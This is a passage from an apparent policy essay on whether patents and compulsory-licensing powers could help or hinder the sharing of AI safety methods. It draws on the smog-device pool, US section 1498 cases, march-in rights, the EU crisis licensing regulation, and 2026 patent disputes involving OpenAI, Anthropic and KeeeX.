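Bittlingmayer's aircraft paper cites his separate article on the agreement, *The Application of the Sherman Act to the Smog Patent Agreement*, for an example of companies that said patent protection had stifled the exchange of technical ideas. Engineers may have kept quiet because a rival who heard about a half-finished device could patent the finished version. If companies have agreed to license their patents to each other, their engineers can talk more freely.

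The same paper's argument for free exchange among aircraft makers also applies to pollution controls, because charging a royalty on a device that already exists could only keep it off some cars.

Some evidence suggests that the members did share serious work. The 1982 judgment lists the technical reports that the car makers exchanged in the two years before the decree. One panel alone received 80 of them. On 7 January 1969, three days before the Justice Department sued, Ford presented 35 pages on controlling nitrogen oxides and Toyota presented 63. The list doesn't show how good the research was, or whether the companies would have done more of it as rivals, but it makes it unlikely that the agreement was only a pretence.

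It is also unclear how much of any delay the agreement caused. *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith* describes the industry's voluntary adoption of crankcase ventilation in 1961 as a cynical attempt to head off California's exhaust standards. The companies then fought state and federal efforts to make the device compulsory. Each company had its own reasons to resist regulation and might have stalled without consulting the others.

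By 1973 even the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that the car makers were "now competing like crazy". The decree may have worked, but the companies would have had to work harder in any case, because the Clean Air Act of 1970 set much tougher emission limits. The Act also provided for compulsory licences of patents needed to meet those limits.

### How sharing can slow everyone down

The most damaging allegation in the case is that the companies promised to wait for one another, but a pool can cause delay even without such a promise.

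Suppose two car makers each sell a million cars a year, and the state will require any pollution device that works. Buyers won't pay extra for it. Developing one costs $5 million. If the inventor can charge its rival $10 a car, it earns $10 million in the first year. Its rival can foresee this, so it has good reason to develop a device of its own.

Now suppose the two companies have agreed to share everything for free. If one invents the device, it spends $5 million and gets nothing from its rival, and the state then requires both to start fitting it. If neither invents anything, the state has nothing to require and neither company spends anything. Each company therefore does best by waiting, whatever it expects the other to do.

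This is worse than the aircraft makers' problem, because a pool member that shared a better wing could still win orders with it. In the car example, using the device only adds to the inventor's expenses, so without a royalty or a head start the inventor gets no reward.

The example depends on the state requiring the device only once someone has shown that it works. If the state set an emissions limit in advance and stuck to it, the companies could not escape it by inventing nothing, and sharing would help them all meet it more cheaply. An outside inventor can have a similar effect, because once an outsider has a working device, the car makers can no longer avoid the requirement by waiting and may prefer to develop their own device rather than pay for the outsider's. This fits the government's account of the 1966 exhaust controls. The alleged rules on publicity and outside patents were so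 harmful because they made it harder for regulators to learn what was possible and less rewarding for an outsider to show them.

A better argument for a common installation date is that a company may lose customers if it adds a costly device before its rivals do, so it might act sooner if they all install the device at the same time. This argument is not very convincing for crankcase ventilation. Cars made in American factories in 1966 were worth just over $2,000 each on average, so a $10 device would have added about half a percent to the price. The argument is stronger for safety measures that add a lot to the cost of a product or delay its sale by months.

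The risk that sharing AI safety methods will discourage invention should therefore depend on whether customers want the method. A developer that invents a better misuse filter can sell its chatbot to more banks, even if other developers get the filter too, so it has a reason to keep improving the filter. Watermarking is closer to the smog device, because a company that does it well mostly gives itself extra work. If the leading developers had to share every advance in watermarking, and the law required only what one of them had already shown to be practical, each could reasonably decide to wait for the others to go first.

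## The powers a government has over patents today

The law that helped bring Wright-Martin into the aircraft pool in 1917 applied only to aircraft patents. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so officials who wanted developers to share safety methods would have to start with existing powers. Some of these let the US government use a patented invention for its own purposes. Others let it make a patent owner license competitors, but only in particular industries or after particular events.

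### Government use

The power that federal agencies use most grew out of a 1910 law that let patent owners sue the government even if they had no contract with it, express or implied. Congress extended the law to contractors in July 1918.

The current version, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, covers the use of an invention "by or for the United States". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) explains that the owner can sue only the government, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner therefore cannot get an injunction or the triple damages sometimes available against private infringers.

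An agency can use this power without declaring an emergency or negotiating with the patent owner. It puts a standard clause in a contract consenting to the use of any patented invention in the work, and the contractor can start building. The owner then has to notice the use and sue. The clause is common, so government use of patents is a routine part of federal purchasing.

A government can also threaten to use this power. In 2001, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer, which owned the patent, roughly halved its price to the government.

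### Where government use stops

A contractor is protected from patent suits only if it has the government's consent and its work is "for the Government". In February 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, found that AeroVironment met both conditions when it built the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for NASA. According to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026), the patent owners had also sued over "Terry", a copy of the helicopter that stayed on Earth. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Patent Risk Boundaries in Government Sponsored R&D* (2026) notes that the protection does not cover a contractor's commercial products sold outside the work the government asked for.

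The law is less clear when the government buys something for the public. In 2020 the US Army agreed to buy Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and eventually paid about $8.2 billion for some 500 million doses. The contract contained the usual consent clause. Two companies with patents on the technology sued Moderna, which replied that they should have sued the government.

In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Arbutus Biopharma Corporation v. Moderna, Inc* (2026), accepted this defence only for the roughly six million doses that went directly to government employees. The court held that the other 494 million were for the public, not for the government. Moderna then settled for $950 million, and Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports that the company may owe up to $1.3 billion more if the Federal Circuit upholds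 the ruling.

The Justice Department supports Moderna, arguing that work is "for the Government" if the government benefits from it, whoever ends up with the product. In an earlier case, for example, section 1498 covered satellites that belonged to Britain, because the programme was vital to American defence. The department also finds it odd that hiring a manufacturer removes the protection under the district court's reading, since section 1498 would have covered every dose if the army had made the vaccine itself and given it away.

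On the other side, a group that includes former judges argues in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* that section 1498 does not apply to vaccine doses that private companies distribute to private citizens. The Federal Circuit heard the case in November 2026. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine work didn't qualify.

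The department's argument about the army seems hard to rebut. But even if Moderna wins, a company would be protected only when the government orders the product. A company that chose on its own to sell vaccines to hospitals would get no protection, however much the public benefited.

A company without a government contract can qualify if the law requires it to use a patented invention and that use benefits the government. The law requires airlines to check passengers' passports, and the owner of a patent on making electronic passports sued Japan Airlines for doing so. In *Iris Corporation v. Japan Airlines Corporation* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the owner could sue only the government. The airline could not obey the law without using the patented passports, so the government had consented to their use. The checks also improved border security and saved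 the government work. The government's lawyer told the court that officials would have to check passports if airlines did not.

This reasoning probably doesn't cover every company that obeys a regulation. The court emphasised that the airline was doing a "quasi-governmental" job. In another case, an oil company had leased drilling rights from the government and needed official approval for how it installed its platform. A court held that the drilling was not for the government, even though the government received a royalty on the oil.

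### What the owner gets, and when

Under Section 1498, a court sets the price after the government has used the invention. A long dispute over helicopters is one example.

The Autogiro Company of America owned patents on rotors. From 1946 to 1964 the government bought more than 2,200 helicopters and similar aircraft for over $639 million, excluding engines. The company could not get an injunction against the manufacturers, so in 1951 it sued the government. In 1967 the court held that 11 of the company's patents were valid and infringed, and then had to decide what they were worth.

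In *Pitcairn v. United States* (1976), according to the U.S. Court of Claims, the government proposed paying at most $532,279, less than a tenth of 1% of the cost of the aircraft. The patent owners wanted $24.6 million in royalties and about $43 million more for delay and inflation. The court heard 57 witnesses over 62 sessions on the amount and on which other aircraft infringed.

It looked for a price that the company had freely accepted, and found several:

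| Licence or offer | Royalty |
|---|---|
| Licences before and during the war | Mostly 5% to 7% of the price of an aircraft |
| Wartime licences for government aircraft | 0.85% |
| 1947 licence to United Aircraft, and offers to other manufacturers | Up to 2% |
| 1949 lump-sum licence to United Aircraft | Well below 2% |

The court chose 2% for aircraft from 1949 onwards. It rejected the 1949 licence as a guide because the company had agreed to it from a weak position. The government was by far the largest customer for helicopters, so the company had little chance of stopping United from making them.

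Judge Nichols thought the same weakness had produced the 2% rate. He argued that the company had cut its price from 5% because manufacturers were going to use its inventions anyway and because it faced decades in court. He would have awarded $20 million in royalties. Another judge, in a partial dissent in the U.S. Court of Claims, wanted to pay much less than 2%, noting that the company had once offered to sell United all its patents for $750,000.

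Nichols had a point, because an owner that cannot legally stop others from using its invention will accept less for it, and a court may then treat that lower price as the market value. However, the threat of an injunction can push a price above what an invention is worth, as in the earlier example of hold-up, so a price agreed without that threat is not necessarily too low.

In July 1977 the U.S. Court of Claims entered judgment for $14.4 million plus $17.0 million for the delay (*Pitcairn v. United States*, 1977), 26 years after the suit began and 13 years after the last patent expired. By 1973 the patent owners had spent about $1.7 million on lawyers, witnesses and other costs.

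Later cases have also been slow. Courthouse News describes a secrecy order that blocked a Honeywell patent until 2000. Honeywell obtained the patent in 2002, sued the government in 2005 and settled for $75 million nearly a decade later. Unlike a large company, a small one that sells safety tools might go out of business waiting that long for its money.

Compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If the government used a patented filter and it prevented a terrorist attack, the government would owe the owner a reasonable royalty, not a share of the value of the damage avoided.

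### Laws that take patents or lower royalties

Congress can also pass a law to condemn particular patents, as it did in the 1917 rider. It then decides who may use the inventions, and can include private companies, but the government must pay just compensation. Congress went further in 1946, when the first Atomic Energy Act revoked patents on atomic weapons and on making fissionable material, and promised to compensate their owners. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000 for a process that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had invented for slowing neutrons.

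Such laws are rare, probably because section 1498 already gives the government what it usually wants. The government needs condemnation mainly when it wants others to use an invention for their own purposes.

The Royalty Adjustment Act of 1942 dealt with patent owners who had already granted a licence. As in 1917, wartime orders could turn a reasonable royalty into an enormous sum. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alma Motor Co. v. Timken-Detroit Axle Co.* (1946) describes the procedure. A department head who thought the royalty a contractor paid was too high could stop the payments, hold a hearing and set a "fair and just" rate. The government kept the savings, and an owner who objected could sue it for the difference.

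In the case before the court, Timken made gearboxes for military vehicles under a licence from Alma. On 2 December 1942 a judge ruled that Timken owed royalties on some of the gearboxes and had no right to challenge the patent. Four weeks later the War Department stopped the payments. In July 1943 it set the royalty at zero because it considered the patent invalid. Alma argued that the act was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding that question.

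The act also worked as a threat. In 1943, when the government could have imposed a cut, the Autogiro Company chose its own wartime rate of 0.85%. But the act gave officials no power over an owner who had refused to license anyone. It remained in force until 1952, and reviving it would take a new law.

### Licences for pollution controls and nuclear power

Two later laws let the government order a patent owner to license private companies. Both put strict conditions on this.

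Under the Clean Air Act, a federal court can order a patent's owner to license it on reasonable terms if a company needs the patent to meet certain emission limits. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency must first ask the attorney general to act. The attorney general must then find that the patent is not reasonably available, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the lack of a licence could substantially reduce competition. This power dates from 1970, but the government appears never to have used it.

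The clause is another reason to read the Japan Airlines ruling on government use narrowly. If a car maker could rely on section 1498 whenever a regulation forced it to use someone's patent, Congress would hardly have needed a separate procedure for emission limits.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission a broader power. After a hearing, it could declare a patent of primary importance to atomic energy "affected with the public interest", and companies could then apply for licences at a reasonable royalty. The aim was to stop the few companies that had worked on the wartime nuclear programme from controlling the civilian industry. The commission seems never to have made such a declaration. The clause is still in the US Code, but it covers only patents applied for before September 1979, nearly all of which have expired.

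These clauses are useful models for a law on AI safety, but neither shows how such a law would work in practice. They may have had an effect without being used, since an owner may agree to a licence to avoid an order. Their lack of use could also mean that few owners refused, or that the conditions were too hard to meet.

### March-in rights

The government has more power over inventions it helped pay for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can usually keep patents on inventions they make with federal funding. In return, the government gets a free licence for its own use. The funding agency can also "march in" and require the owner to license someone else on reasonable terms.

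The agency may do this if the owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention into practical use, or if licensing is necessary to meet health or safety needs. Two other grounds concern public uses required by regulation and a preference for American manufacturing. The agency can act without suing, though the owner can appeal to a court.

Unlike government use, march-in can help a company selling to ordinary customers. But from 1980 to 2024, agencies received several petitions to use it, mainly about expensive drugs, and granted none. In August 2025 the Commerce Department told Harvard that it was starting the march-in process for the university's federally funded patents, during a wider dispute between Harvard and the administration.

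The "health or safety needs" condition could plausibly cover a method for preventing an AI system from helping to make a pathogen. The funding condition is a greater obstacle, because the act would not cover a method that a company developed with its own money, even if the company had built on published university research.

### Licences ordered in antitrust cases

Courts have most often forced patent owners to license competitors as a remedy in antitrust cases. They entered more than 100 such judgments between 1941 and 1959, most with the companies' consent. The Justice Department usually has to sue first, although the Federal Trade Commission can also order licences.

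One decree involved Bendix, a maker of aircraft instruments. In 1942 the government accused it of making cartel agreements with foreign companies, including German and Japanese ones. Bendix denied the charges but settled in 1946. *United States and Alien Property Custodian v. Bendix Aviation Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1946) transferred about 136 patents to the official in charge of seized enemy property, who had to license them to applicants for free. Bendix had to license another 144 at a reasonable royalty.

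A decree can therefore open hundreds of patents to an entire industry, sometimes without payment. Its effect on invention depends on who can use the patents, as the Bell case showed. But to get a decree, the government needs evidence that a company has broken competition law, or at least a case strong enough to make the company settle. In the United States, a patent owner generally does not break the law just by refusing to grant licenses.

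### The duty to pay, for patents and secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Court of Claims treated the government's use of the Autogiro patents as such a taking, in which the government acquired a licence rather than the patents.

For a few years it was unclear whether the amendment protected patents at all. Fortune's *Supremes dodge big patent case* (2007) describes a suit by Zoltek over Lockheed's use of Zoltek's patented process on a government project. The Federal Circuit ruled that section 1498 did not cover the use and that the amendment did not treat patents as property, which would have left Zoltek with nothing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but in 2012 the Federal Circuit changed its mind about section 1498 and withdrew the earlier ruling. In 2015 the Supreme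 Court quoted with approval its own earlier statement that the government must pay for using a patented invention. Courts would be very unlikely to uphold a law that took safety patents without paying for them.

Many useful AI methods are kept secret rather than patented. The Supreme Court considered trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data when reviewing competitors' applications, and could publish some of it.

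The court held that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment, but its answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Was it a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No, in general |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke the promise and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
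| After September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose data under published rules | No |

After 1978 Monsanto knew the rules and could choose whether to seek permission to sell. The court also accepted that the government could let competitors benefit from the data, because this avoided duplicate research and brought products to market sooner. The court would probably see a similar public purpose in sharing safety methods.

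This suggests that Congress could require AI developers to disclose future safety methods as a condition of a licence to sell their systems, perhaps without paying for them. But the Supreme Court has since limited the argument. In the 2015 case, which was about raisins, it said that permission to sell a hazardous pesticide was a special benefit, while selling raisins was not. A court would have to decide whether permission to sell an advanced AI model is also a special benefit. Even if the model is dangerous enough for that, the government could rely on *Monsanto* much less to obtain secrets that a developer already had and never agreed to submit.

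### International limits and the European regulation

Governments must also follow the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Article 31 allows a government to use a patent, or let others use it, without the owner's consent. The government must consider each case on its merits, limit the use to the purpose it was authorized for and pay the owner adequately. The proposed user must normally try to get a licence on reasonable terms first, though a government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.

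A single order covering every AI safety patent would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to consider each case separately. Article 31 also requires the use to be mainly for supplying the domestic market, which doesn't suit an AI system that people use all over the world. A government can waive this condition when correcting anticompetitive behaviour. But only another government could bring a complaint under the treaty, so the patent owner would have to persuade its own government to act.

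Article 31 has a special rule for blocking patents. In the earlier kettle example, a country could let Ben use Anna's patent if his switch was an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. Anna would then be entitled to a licence for the switch on reasonable terms. The United States has no general law of this kind, but some European countries do. They can also grant licences in the public interest. In 2016, for example, a German court let Merck keep selling an HIV drug despite another company's patent, because some patients needed it.

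The EU now has its own power to grant compulsory patent licenses in a crisis, under *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which legislators adopted on 16 December 2025. The regulation took effect in every member state on 19 January 2026 without the need for national laws, according to Chambers' *New EU Regulation on Compulsory Licenses in Crisis or Emergency Situations*.

The European Commission can grant a single compulsory licence for the whole EU, but only for products relevant to a crisis. The Brussels Times' *EU adopts new compulsory licensing rules for crisis management* reports that a licence must be a last resort and limited in scope and duration, and that the owner must be paid fairly. The Hellenic Industrial Property Organisation, Greece's patent office, adds that the EU must already have declared a crisis or emergency. ECTA (2026), an association of trademark specialists, notes that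 only the types of crisis listed in an annex count, although legislators could change the list.

The negotiators' deal on the regulation excludes computer chips, gas and defence products. Their statement, which Cibeles reposted, also says that owners do not have to disclose trade secrets. This could make a licence much less useful, because a patent often leaves out practical details that a user needs. ECTA asks whether a licensee could obtain this know-how under a clause that forbids owners to undermine the licensing process. The regulation seems a poor fit for AI safety anyway, because developers need safety methods before a crisis.

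### Whether any of this reaches a private AI developer

Suppose a company has a valid US patent on a misuse filter and refuses to license it. A rival developer wants to put the same filter in a chatbot that it sells to the public. Under current law, each power would help the rival only in these circumstances:

| Power | When the rival could use the filter |
|---|---|
| Government use | In a version that a federal agency orders |
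| Royalty Adjustment Act | Never, since the act has lapsed |
| Clean Air Act and Atomic Energy Act | Never, since the filter has nothing to do with emissions or nuclear power |
| March-in rights | If the owner made the invention with federal funding |
| Antitrust decree | If the owner has broken competition law, or settles a case |
| EU crisis licence | In the EU only, if the owner has a patent there and the filter is relevant to a declared crisis of a listed type |

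So the government could not simply order the company to share its filter. It could buy safer AI systems for its own staff without the patent owner's permission and compensate the owner later. If the Federal Circuit agrees with the Justice Department about Moderna, an agency could probably also buy a filter and give it to schools or hospitals. But the rival's ordinary sales would still infringe the patent.

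Patents on training methods are harder to analyse. A developer might use a patented method once, while training a model for a federal agency, and then sell the same model to everyone. Section 1498 would probably cover the training if the contract called for it. US law also restricts sales of products made by a patented process, but courts have held that information alone is not such a product, and they have not settled whether a trained model is one. An agency could avoid shielding the developer from a patent claim over the training by limiting its consent in the contract.

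Congress could also try to rely on the reasoning in the Japan Airlines case. Suppose it required every large developer to screen requests for help with biological weapons, and nobody could do this well without the patented filter. Developers could argue that they were doing security work for the government, so the patent owner should sue the government instead. The argument would be weaker if other filters worked, because a developer could then obey the law without infringing the patent. It would also be weaker for a general duty to make AI systems safe, which looks more like an emission limit than a passport check. A state law would not be enough, because section 1498 requires the federal government's consent.

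This approach would need a new safety law but no new patent law. The government would pay for each developer's use of the filter, and the owner would still not have to share its code, training data or know-how.

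## Whether patents block work on AI safety

Forcing AI developers into a patent pool would have little point unless patents were holding up safety work, and so far they mostly don't seem to be. The best-known safety methods are either free for anyone to use or kept secret by the companies that use them. The closest thing to a blocked method is a set of tools for labelling AI-generated images, which is the subject of a patent dispute. The patent belongs to a French software company rather than a leading AI developer.

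### A test for deadlock

A patent can run for its full 20 years without stopping anyone. It creates a deadlock over a safety method only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A valid claim covers the method.
2. Developers have no practical way round the claim.
3. The owner refuses to license the patent, or asks so much that the method is no longer worth using.
4. As a result, somebody who would have used the method does without it.

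Even the Wright patent may not have passed this test. It met the first condition and probably the second. But Wright-Martin offered licences to all the major manufacturers, though the price may have been too high for small ones. Historians still disagree about whether the patent led anyone to stop building aircraft.

Whether a royalty is too high depends on how the developer benefits from the method. Suppose a misuse filter and a watermark each carry a royalty of $2 million a year. The filter brings a developer $50 million of business from banks, so the developer pays. The watermark attracts no customers and mainly helps the developer's reputation, a benefit it values at $1 million, so it drops the watermark. A royalty that developers would readily pay for commercial technology might therefore stop them from using a safety method that customers don't want.

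The fourth condition is hard to check because developers rarely announce that they have decided against a method, and companies usually keep licensing talks confidential. A lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that patents have not deterred anyone from using a method.

### Patents on safety methods

Basic training on human feedback fails the test's first condition. OpenAI published the method without patenting it, according to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), which analyzed the 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. (A family is a group of filings on the same invention, often in several countries.) The publication is now prior art, earlier public knowledge that prevents anyone from validly patenting the same method later.

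Prior art protects only what the publication disclosed. A company could still patent an improvement, such as a cheaper way to collect people's comparisons of two answers. Other developers could keep using the original method, so the patent would matter only if the improvement became as essential as the aileron was to aircraft.

OpenAI has applied to patent a misuse filter (US2024362421A1), a program that flags text that is sexual, hateful, violent or about self-harm. The developer trains the program, uses the results to clean up the training examples, and repeats this until the results stabilize. The method also tries to detect when a filter reacts to a single loaded word regardless of context. But PatentVest lists this only as an application, and OpenAI can't enforce it until the patent office grants it. If the office did grant claims on this training loop, a rival could probably train its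 filter another way.

Three other OpenAI inventions include some kind of safety check:

| Patent or application | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US12387007B2 | A large model teaches a smaller one to remove personal information from text | Granted |
| US12406207B2 | A model checks each assistant that a user builds against OpenAI's policies before it goes live | Granted |
| US2025348183A1 | An agent that operates a computer describes its next action, and a separate check blocks the action if it looks dangerous | Application |

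The last of these could be the most troublesome for safety work, because checking what an agent plans to do before it acts is an obvious way to supervise it, and a patent claim covering every such check would be hard to avoid. The actual claims are probably much narrower, since PatentVest worked mostly from the descriptions in the patents, which are usually broader than the claims. The invention as a whole is a transparent layer that sits over other programs, takes screenshots, and clicks for the user. If a claim requires all of this as well as the safety check, a developer that uses only the check does not infringe it.

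PatentVest found no OpenAI patents on evaluation methods and almost none on safety and alignment generally, which would include interpretability. Such patents would also be hard to enforce, because a developer runs its evaluations and interpretability tools on its own computers, and a patent owner would struggle to find out which ones it used.

Anthropic has even less. It owns about 17 patent families but filed only about one itself, on an agent that operates a computer. It acquired nearly all the rest, some of them originally from IBM. So two of the companies that do the most safety research have patented almost none of it.

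Two things limit what we can conclude from this. Patent offices normally keep applications secret for about 18 months, so recent filings are not yet public. Google, Microsoft and IBM also have far more patents than OpenAI or Anthropic, and one of them could own a very important one, for example on watermarking.

There is no sign that OpenAI has used any of its relevant patents to block others. Lumenci, a patent consultancy, lists no litigation over any of OpenAI's patents. That could change, since a company under financial pressure may start to enforce patents it once held only for defence, or sell them to someone who will.

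### The dispute over content labels

Adobe, OpenAI and other companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to attach records of origin to images and other files. These records, like watermarks, are borderline examples of safety methods.

On 17 June 2025 KeeeX, a company founded in Marseille in 2014, sued both companies over their use of these labels. It also sued Truepic, which makes tools for verifying images, as well as the coalition and the body that runs it. KeeeX brought the case in the Unified Patent Court, which can rule on a European patent for many EU countries at once. The patent at issue, EP2949070, is in force in eight of them, including France, Germany and Italy, and lasts until 2034, according to ip fray's *UPC gets world's first serious patent lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

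Claim 1 covers a way of checking whether anyone has changed a file. A program calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. If a photo's fingerprint is 7F3A, the program writes that code into the photo next to a marker. Later, another program finds the marker, reads the code, and recalculates the fingerprint, leaving out the bits that store the code. If it gets 7F3A, the photo is unchanged. Editing even one pixel would almost certainly produce a different result.

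ip fray thinks the claim may cover products that follow the C2PA standard. The coalition's members let one another use their patents on the standard without royalties, but KeeeX never joined, so it made no such promise.

The defendants argue that the patent is invalid. In March 2026 KeeeX proposed narrower claims, and the defendants responded with ten more pieces of prior art. KeeeX asked to change the claims again in June, but the Unified Patent Court's *Procedural Order* (2026) of 25 June rejected the request because KeeeX could have proposed these changes in March. A full panel upheld the refusal in the court's *Procedural Order* (2026) of 29 July. The two sides also disagree about how a digital fingerprint differs from a digital signature, which uses a secret key to show who vouches for a file. This could affect what the claims cover. As of the 29 July order, the court had not ruled on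 validity or infringement.

A company might be able to avoid claim 1 by keeping the fingerprint in a separate database, since the claim involves a fingerprint inside the file. But one company would struggle to do this alone, because everyone else's tools have to be able to read its labels. The coalition could change the standard, but companies have already built products around it, and hold-up is most likely in situations like this.

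KeeeX wants a permanent injunction as well as damages. It objects especially to the defendants giving away verification software, which it called "uncontrollable infringement", according to the Unified Patent Court's *Order* (2025) from November. One of the accused tools, c2patool, is a free program for handling C2PA records. Even a modest royalty per copy could be a serious problem for free software, because users pay nothing and the distributor often can't tell how many copies exist.

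KeeeX may not have refused anyone a license, though. The published orders do not show what terms it offered, or whether it would settle for money. It told the press only that it was protecting its innovations and customers, and it did not rule out suing other companies (KeeeX, 2025).

An injunction would also apply only in some countries. KeeeX asked the court to cover Britain, Switzerland, Spain, Ireland, Norway and Poland as well. The court at first agreed to hear those claims, but appeal judges held in March 2026 that it had no power to do so (Lennox 2026, *OpenAI, Adobe Dodge French Co.'s Extra-Territorial UPC Case*). KeeeX says it has also filed patents in the United States, but this lawsuit cannot stop anyone from using the labels there.

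The case therefore meets none of the four conditions for certain, but it could come to meet all of them. If KeeeX wins an injunction and won't license the patent on workable terms, companies may have to withdraw labelling tools in some of Europe's largest countries. Companies would face more pressure if the law required those tools. When the law requires a particular method, its patent owner can demand better terms because developers can no longer drop the method. EU transparency rules have already led Anthropic to add watermarks to its text, according to Masnick (2026), but KeeeX's claim 1 does not seem to cover a watermark made through word choice, because the text contains no stored fingerprint.

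### Who holds AI patents

The aircraft pool began with about 130 patents. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that nine companies hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. These companies are the members of the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), a voluntary patent-sharing body launched in April 2026.

The number of inventions they would share is probably much smaller. According to LexisNexis data in the same article, about 41% of Anthropic's patents would qualify for sharing, and these would be 0.3% of the members' total. If Anthropic has 17 patent families, about seven would qualify, which implies a total of about 2,300 families. The larger figure may count each country's patents separately or define foundational AI more broadly.

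Even 2,300 is far more than 130, so AI patents are clearly not fewer than aircraft patents were. Whether they are more concentrated is harder to say. Among SAIL's members, they are:

| Company | Share of members' qualifying patents | Share of its own patents that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 31.7% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| The other six members | 7.8% | 1.7% for Meta |

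IBM and Microsoft together own 92% of these patents. Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon also have large collections, but none of them was a member of SAIL when the figures came out. Chinese owners' combined collection is close to SAIL's in size and quality. Universities and small companies hold AI patents too, and some of them are now suing.

A patent count is also a poor measure of who can block whom. The aircraft pool held 130 patents, but only two were important enough that their owners received a fixed payment on every aircraft. In that sense, control over aircraft patents was extremely concentrated. Nobody has shown which AI patents, if any, a developer cannot do without, so there is no good basis for saying that control over AI is even more concentrated.

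The leading AI developers are not the leading patent owners. IBM has about 200 times as many qualifying patents as Anthropic, although Anthropic makes much stronger models. By PatentVest's count, OpenAI's patents cite Microsoft's 96 times, IBM's 76 times and Google's 70 times. These citations suggest that older companies did much of the patenting in the areas where OpenAI now sells products, though a citation doesn't mean that OpenAI infringes the earlier patent.

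If many owners held patents that every developer needed, the problem would be worse than in 1917, because separate royalties add up and a pool is harder to form with more owners. A government might have to find and persuade dozens of owners, whereas in 1917 it could concentrate on two.

### China's share

A patent applies only in the country that grants it, so an American company that trains and sells its models in the United States does not infringe a Chinese patent. This limits Chinese companies' ability to block others, even though China accounts for 74% of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, according to a Stanford report that Scherer cites.

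To stop that company, a Chinese inventor also needs an American patent. The inventor normally has a year after the first application to file in another country, or to start an international application that gives more time. Each country's office examines the invention separately, and the inventor has to pay fees and usually translation costs. Many inventors don't file abroad, particularly if they don't expect to do business there. The 74% figure therefore doesn't show the number that matters to an American developer, which is how many American patents Chinese owners hold on methods the developer needs. The figure also counts filings, and an office may reject many of them.

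Chinese patents would matter to an American developer that wanted to sell in China. A published Chinese application is also prior art in other countries, including the United States, so it can prevent an American company from patenting the same safety method.

### The suits of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now face several patent suits in the United States. These are the main ones filed since July 2026:

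| Plaintiff | Defendant | Date and court | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tennessee Research Foundation | Anthropic | 20 July, Delaware | Two, on neural networks inspired by neuroscience |
| Many Worlds 2T Innovations | OpenAI | 31 August, eastern Texas | Five, on search, recommendations and text generation |
| Flinn AI Technologies | OpenAI and Anthropic, in separate suits | 12 November, Delaware | The same five in both suits, on attention and related methods |

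The Tennessee foundation is a nonprofit, separate from the university, that licenses the university's inventions. It wants damages and an order to stop the infringement, as Brittain reported for Reuters. It accuses Anthropic of using methods the company never licensed, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. The foundation is complaining that it wasn't paid, which does not suggest that it refused Anthropic a license.

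Infringement may be difficult to prove. According to a machine-written summary published by Hetzscholdt in *AI's intellectual-property reckoning will not end with training data*, the foundation treats features of Anthropic's coding agent, such as its prompts, memory and schedulers, as the "neurons" and "synapses" in its patents. A court would have to decide whether those terms cover such features.

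Many Worlds' patents are closer to how a chatbot ordinarily works. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026) describes them. Patent 12,299,603 covers a search that turns stored texts and a user's question into lists of numbers, then finds the texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Patent 12,307,388 covers a setting that lets the user control how a model picks its next word from the likely candidates. The other three, 8,676,742, 8,843,433 and 10,699,202, cover ways of choosing or writing content to suit a user's past behaviour. Many Worlds wants royalties, extra damages for deliberate infringement, and an injunction.

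Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that Flinn, a Texas company, is suing Anthropic over methods used to train its chatbot, Claude. Attention lets a model give more weight to the words that matter most for the word it is working on, and nearly all large language models depend on it. The five patents date back to applications from 2015 and 2016, but the patent office issued them all in 2025. They contain 1,080 claims, according to *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaints. Flinn has so far accused OpenAI and Anthropic of infringing only a few of those claims. Patent suits usually take years to reach trial, and these may too.

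None of these patents is specifically about safety, but some could affect safety work. A researcher searching a million conversations for attempts to make a biological weapon would probably use the kind of search that Many Worlds says it owns, because a keyword search would miss unusually worded requests. Patents like these, if courts uphold them, could burden safety researchers more than any patent on a safety method. A pool limited to safety methods would not include them.

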